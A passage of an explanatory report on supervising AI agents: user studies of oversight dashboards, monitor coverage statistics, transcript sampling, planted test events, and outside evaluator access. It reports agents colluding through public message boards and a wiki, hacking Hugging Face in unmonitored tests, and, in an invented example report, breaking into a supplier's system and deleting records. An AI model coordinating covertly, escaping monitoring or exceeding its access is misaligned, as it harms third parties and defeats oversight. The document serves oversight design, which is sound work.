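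The study is too small to rule out a real improvement. Participants could also open the websites themselves, and many redid the task, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. If each person judged one wrong answer on one display, researchers would need about 165 people per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the share of wrong answers caught from 54 to 69 per cent. Experiments with 12 people can't settle which display is better, though they can reveal problems that designers should fix.

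### Atlas and AgentGUI

Researchers who leave an agent working for hours have to reconstruct afterwards what it did. Atlas, a workspace for this purpose, shows the run as a tree. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and users can open it to read the recorded reason. They can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and findings from the run as a table, a timeline or a graph.

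In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the workspace of the same name with 14 researchers. Each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. Both tools gave access to the complete transcript, so the test compared how they arranged the information.

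The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from zero to 20. Every participant preferred Atlas for finding out what the agent had decided and why. In the ordinary version, many struggled to find the options the agent had rejected, although the transcript mentioned them.

All of these results are participants' opinions. The study did not count the errors participants caught, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that checking became more accurate. A later trial, in which six participants used Atlas for about a week, produced one encouraging case. One participant had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data. Nobody knows how many similar problems the six users missed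 during the trial.

AgentGUI, another new tool, displays many agents at once as workers in a pixel-art office. Users can click an agent's desk to see its actions, files and use of time. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with eight people. Each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in an existing dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93 per cent correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80 per cent with the dashboard. Part of the difference in accuracy came from one score of 50 per cent on the dashboard.

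This is better evidence than a preference survey because the answers could be marked right or wrong. But the questions told people what to look for and the quiz gave guidance on where to find it, which put them in much the same position as an engineer investigating a known fault. The evaluation does not show whether AgentGUI would help a supervisor notice a problem when she doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. It also tested people only on single finished runs, not on the view of the whole office.

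AgentGUI also has an automated manager, an AI model that compares an agent's work with its task and sends the work back if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on four small models, with 50 runs for each. One audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent for one model and from 92 to 98 per cent for the largest. Software can therefore catch some omissions before anyone looks at a screen. The test checked only whether the required files existed, not whether their contents were right.

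### Supervising many agents at once

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating attention, in which the supervisor has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose 20 agents each finish two pieces of work an hour, and their supervisor spends five minutes on each check. She can check 12 of the 40 pieces. If she catches 39 per cent of the faults in the work she checks, as the programmers did, she will catch about 12 per cent of all faults. If a display cut the time for each check by 38 per cent, as AgentGUI did for answering questions, she could check 19 pieces and catch about 19 per cent. Choosing better which pieces to check could help even more. If her 12 pieces included 60 per cent of the faulty ones, she would catch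 about 23 per cent without working any faster.

A faster display therefore helps even if it doesn't make people more accurate, as long as they use the time saved to check more. They may instead use it to run more agents. If the supervisor with the faster display went from 20 agents to 32, she would again catch only about 12 per cent of the faults, and she would miss 60 per cent more faults than at the start.

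*ParallelPilot* (2026) gives some reason to think that clear displays help. It describes a tool for people who supervise several coding agents at once, a situation in which controlled studies still seem to be scarce. The 16 participants completed more tickets (units of programming work), ran more agents at the same time, and spent less effort keeping track of them. These are gains in output and convenience, and a completed ticket can still contain a hidden fault. Some participants also felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking, and they knew when an agent needed them but not always how to redirect it.

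Agents that influence each other are harder to supervise. In the experiments on hidden faults and wrong answers, people reviewed one agent's work at a time and could do well without comparing two agents. The results therefore don't show whether a reviewer would notice cooperation like that of the July agents.

None of these experiments were designed to test executives, so applying the results to them involves some guesswork. Executives will probably show the same misplaced confidence, because it appeared even among people who knew how to do the work they were checking. Executives usually know less about the task and see a shorter summary, but they can also question their staff, and they seldom have to judge whether a piece of code is correct. They more often decide whether to stop a test or delay a release, and the agent studies did not measure how well people make such decisions.

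An executive can at least find out how well her own reviewers do. Staff could plant known faults in 50 runs and count how many the reviewers catch, which would estimate the true share of such faults they catch to within about 14 percentage points. This has the same limitation as testing a monitor on known bad runs, but it would be much more informative than asking the reviewers how confident they feel.

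## Reports that keep the detail within reach

Redrawing a summary can't restore the information it leaves out. A company can instead change what the summary contains, and let its readers and some outsiders check it against the underlying records. These methods don't seem to have been tested on executives in controlled trials, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic and on incidents such as the one in July.

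### What to put beside the totals

A report should state how much agent activity the monitor did not read. OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a count of its alerts would have looked reassuring. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives the possibility that monitors do not cover all deployments as an example of a risk that depends on a company's procedures.

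Readers can't interpret a coverage figure unless they know what it is a percentage of. OpenAI estimated that the July message board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the service that hosted it. METR found that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of that activity because many had gaps. "95 per cent coverage" could describe either of the first two figures, and readers would not learn of the gaps from either.

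If a monitor covers a share c of all runs and finds violations in a share r of those, then

overall rate = c × r + (1 − c) × u

where u is the unknown rate in the other runs. With 80 per cent coverage and a rate of 0.1 per cent in the monitored runs, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 20.08 per cent. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range if the unmonitored runs resemble the rest, but companies may leave out exactly the tests where agents behave worst. To calculate c at all, a company needs a count of its agents that doesn't depend on the monitor, for example from its computing bills.

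The report should also list the most severe cases beside the rate, because totals and averages hide them. Each entry should include what staff don't yet know. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A company with such a log could take the list from it.

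AI models do not yet choose the cases reliably. METR found that its AI analysts often failed to highlight the most important findings. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called their analysis "very credulous" in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A person should therefore read the relevant transcripts before a case is added to the list or left off. The list also needs fixed definitions of severity. Otherwise, the five worst cases of a quiet month may look as alarming as the five worst of a terrible one.

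Splitting rates by risk group keeps readers from mistaking a change in the mix of work for a change in behaviour. It takes almost no extra work when the labels already exist, but it produces small groups, whose rates are uncertain. Two violations in 40 runs is a rate of 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 17 per cent, so the report should print the counts as well. Staff should fix the groups before the month begins, so that nobody can improve a rate by moving runs between them.

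### Showing which agents were in contact

Separate counts of agents and violations can't show whether 20 faults were unrelated or part of one joint effort. To reconstruct what happened in July, METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Software can do this routinely by linking two agents whenever one reads something the other wrote, then counting the agents in each connected group. An engineer might want to see the whole network, but a director might need only the size of the largest unplanned group.

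Google's Antigravity, a tool for programming with AI agents, has a /swarm command that puts a team of agents to work in parallel. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, says in Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* that engineers who tested the feature did not want "an opaque black box". Its display for engineers therefore has a live message board, a list of agents and a graph of their work, and users can inspect or redirect any agent.

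Releasebot's copy of the changelog, *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), has an entry for version 2.31.0, dated 9 November, that includes /swarm in its heading but does not mention live messages. The claim that users can watch the messages therefore rests on Google's interview with Mohan, which gives no evidence on whether people who watch them catch more problems. The board presumably shows only messages sent through it, while the July agents communicated through a service meant for something else.

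Tracking links between agents means logging what they read as well as what they write, which produces a lot more data. It can also overstate how connected the agents are, because one harmless shared file could link thousands of them. To avoid this, staff would have to exclude the links they expect.

### Does anyone open the records?

Drill-down helps only if readers use it. It sometimes reveals problems, as when an Atlas user discovered that an experiment had not obtained the intended data. Vendors describe drill-down as a feature, but published figures on how often executives use it are hard to find.

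An example from a public website suggests what such figures might look like. Collusion.wiki examines agents, apparently from OpenAI, that had been posting on a little-used German-language wiki. It attributes 55 of the internet addresses that visited the wiki to OpenAI employees, because 13 are registered to the company and the other 42 behaved very similarly. On one day in late June, 33 of these addresses visited, accounting for 30 per cent of all page views attributed to staff. If the attribution is right, quite a few people looked at the records. The logs cannot show what those people concluded or whether they told anyone.

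A company could easily collect similar data on how its own dashboard is used. If none of its directors has opened a transcript in six months, the link to the transcripts isn't helping them, and someone should bring a transcript to the meeting. But the company shouldn't make the number of clicks a target, because directors would soon learn to click without reading.

### Reading transcripts at random

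Monitors and severe-case lists direct attention to behaviour that somebody expected. Reading a random sample of transcripts can reveal unexpected behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the monitor being right.

If a share p of runs contains some behaviour, the chance that one random transcript does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n transcripts all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one case, staff need to bring that down to 0.05, so

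n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The number rises quickly for rare behaviour. The last column assumes that readers recognise only 39 per cent of the cases they see, as the programmers did with hidden faults:

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Transcripts to read | Time at ten minutes each | Transcripts if readers recognise 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours | 7,680 |
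| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours | 76,813 |

Reading 299 transcripts without finding a behaviour shows only that it probably occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs. In a million runs, it could still occur nearly 10,000 times. A director who reads three transcripts before each meeting will learn what an agent's work looks like, but has only a 3 per cent chance each time of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100.

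Ten minutes is realistic only for short runs. The transcripts METR received were often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. For runs like these, staff would have to read random passages and could miss a violation elsewhere in the transcript.

Sampling from the right group makes the behaviour much easier to find. Suppose 1 per cent of all runs contain it, and all of these are among the riskiest tenth. The rate in that group is 10 per cent, so 29 transcripts are enough. But if staff are wrong about where the risk lies, they will find nothing and may feel safer than they should. A sensible compromise is to take most of the sample from high-risk work and some from everything else.

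### Planting events to test the report

A company can also test whether its reports get warnings to the people who need them. Over several months, someone outside the reporting team plants 20 harmless events in the records. One might be a simulated agent copying invented customer data to a folder it has no reason to use. The person who planted the events keeps a private list of them and counts how many prompt a question from the intended reader. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags.

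If readers notice 12 of the 20, the observed rate q is 60 per cent. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the range of plausible true rates. With n events and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

(q + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(q(1 − q) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The range runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. This is wide, but it still shows that readers miss a good share of events like these. With 48 noticed out of 80, the range would narrow to between 49 and 70 per cent.

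The organiser should also record the stage at which each missed event was lost. Suppose 14 of the 20 events appeared in the final report and readers asked about 12 of those. Six events never reached the report, and readers didn't ask about two that did. A better chart would have helped with those two at most, so the company should look first at how staff handle and escalate alerts.

Planted events take up staff time, and people who know about them may dismiss a real alert as another exercise. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff traced an alert to a test and let the run continue. Staff should treat every event as real until the organiser confirms otherwise, so the organiser has to be reachable at any hour. Afterwards, the organiser should remove the planted events from the company's statistics.

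### Letting outsiders see the records

The people who prepare a company's reports normally work for it, so a board committee has good reason to want someone else to examine the records. The value of an outside examination depends heavily on its terms. Researchers from METR and Redwood, who spent six days at OpenAI, agreed with the company on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

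The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They could not query the model responsible for most of the hacking or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their questions also did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate, all of which a board would want to know.

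The Indian Express reports that OpenAI "dictated the terms" and limited the investigation to a single week. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism about time is fair in substance. "Dictated the terms" is a little strong, given where six of the questions came from. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice to make up for limitations in the early data.

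METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But it also acknowledges that it worried harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. An outsider who needs to be invited back is in a weaker position than an auditor whom companies must admit by law.

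Control over publication remained in dispute in the autumn. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Under the same terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR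 can publicly question a redaction.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive access to OpenAI's monitoring systems, among other things, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

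Apollo, one of the four, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This could help a board committee, because a published refusal or a disputed redaction shows directors where to ask questions.

Collusion.wiki hosts a searchable, downloadable copy of about 18,000 posts. Its researchers needed no company's permission because the agents had posted in public, and they have tried to remove personal information. They attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial but fairly strong evidence: the agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5 per cent of some 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses.

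The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and they note that neither OpenAI's nor METR's final report on that incident explicitly mentions the wiki. Outsiders can now check the researchers' conclusions post by post, which they can't do with METR's. But the archive lacks the agents' private reasoning, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Most companies could not publish their own records this freely, because transcripts often contain customers' data and trade secrets.

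### A board report before and after

Here is an invented monthly report of a familiar kind, with a green status at the top:

| AI agents, October: GREEN | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations as a share of runs | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Average severity of violations (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Tasks completed | 91% | 93% |
| Overall risk rating | Medium | Medium |

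*Comment: activity grew by a quarter while the violation rate fell. No action needed.*

The redesigned page covers the same two months and still fits on one sheet:

*Decision for the board: whether to pause security tests until the monitor covers them, which will take about two weeks. Management recommends a pause. The tests will pause on 9 November unless the board decides otherwise.*

| AI agents, October | September | October |
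|---|---|---|
| High-risk runs the monitor covered | 5,000 of 8,000 (63%) | 4,000 of 12,000 (33%) |
| Low-risk runs the monitor covered | All 72,000 | All 88,000 |
| Violations in monitored high-risk runs | 75 (1.5%) | 76 (1.9%), within normal variation |
| Violations in monitored low-risk runs | 29 (0.04%) | 44 (0.05%), within normal variation |
| Estimated violations in unmonitored runs | No estimate | About 160 (70 to 340) |
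| Largest group of agents in unplanned contact | 2 | 23 |
| Planted events that directors noticed, past year | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

*Most severe cases, with links to the transcripts:*

- *Level 5: 23 agents in an unmonitored security test exchanged files and entered a supplier's computer system without permission. Staff stopped them on 19 October and told the supplier. Staff do not yet know whether the agents copied any data.*
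- *Level 4: an agent deleted 3,000 customer records. Staff restored them all from a backup.*
- *Level 3: an agent sent a draft contract to the wrong customer, who has confirmed deleting it.*

The decision replaces the green status and the comment. The status was green because the violation rate was below a target, which had nothing to do with whether the board needed to act. The "medium" rating is gone too, because it would have been the same with or without the break-in at the supplier. The new page also sets out what will happen if the board does nothing, so the tests can't keep running by default just because the agenda is crowded.

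The old page showed the number of runs but not how many of them the monitor had read. In October the monitor read 92 per cent of all runs, but the 8,000 it did not read were all high-risk. Listing high-risk runs separately from the others shows that the monitor covered only a third of the high-risk work, down from nearly two-thirds in September.

The old violation rate was falsely reassuring. It divided the 120 known violations by all 100,000 runs, including the 8,000 that nobody had checked, and it fell because low-risk work had grown. On the new page the rate rises in both groups, but a control chart of earlier months shows that neither rise is unusual. Without that note, the new page might have caused a false alarm.

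To estimate the number of violations in the unmonitored runs, staff read 300 of them, chosen at random. This took about 50 hours and turned up six violations, a rate of 2 per cent. That rate implies about 160 violations in 8,000 runs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 70 to 340. There may well have been more violations in the unmonitored runs than in all the others.

One of the six led staff to the group of 23 agents. The staff were somewhat lucky, because a sample of that size had only about a 58 per cent chance of including any of the 23. The line for unplanned contact shows that the agents were working together, which a count of 23 violations would not show. The case is also at the top of the list that replaces the average severity, which had stayed at 1.4 throughout. Directors who want to know more can open the transcripts, and the company logs whether they do.

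The share of tasks completed now appears in a separate productivity report, where it is useful. In this report, it encouraged readers to think that agents that finish their work must be behaving well. The report includes a line on planted events because directors may assume they would notice a serious problem on the page. In the past year, they missed eight of the 20 problems planted to test them.
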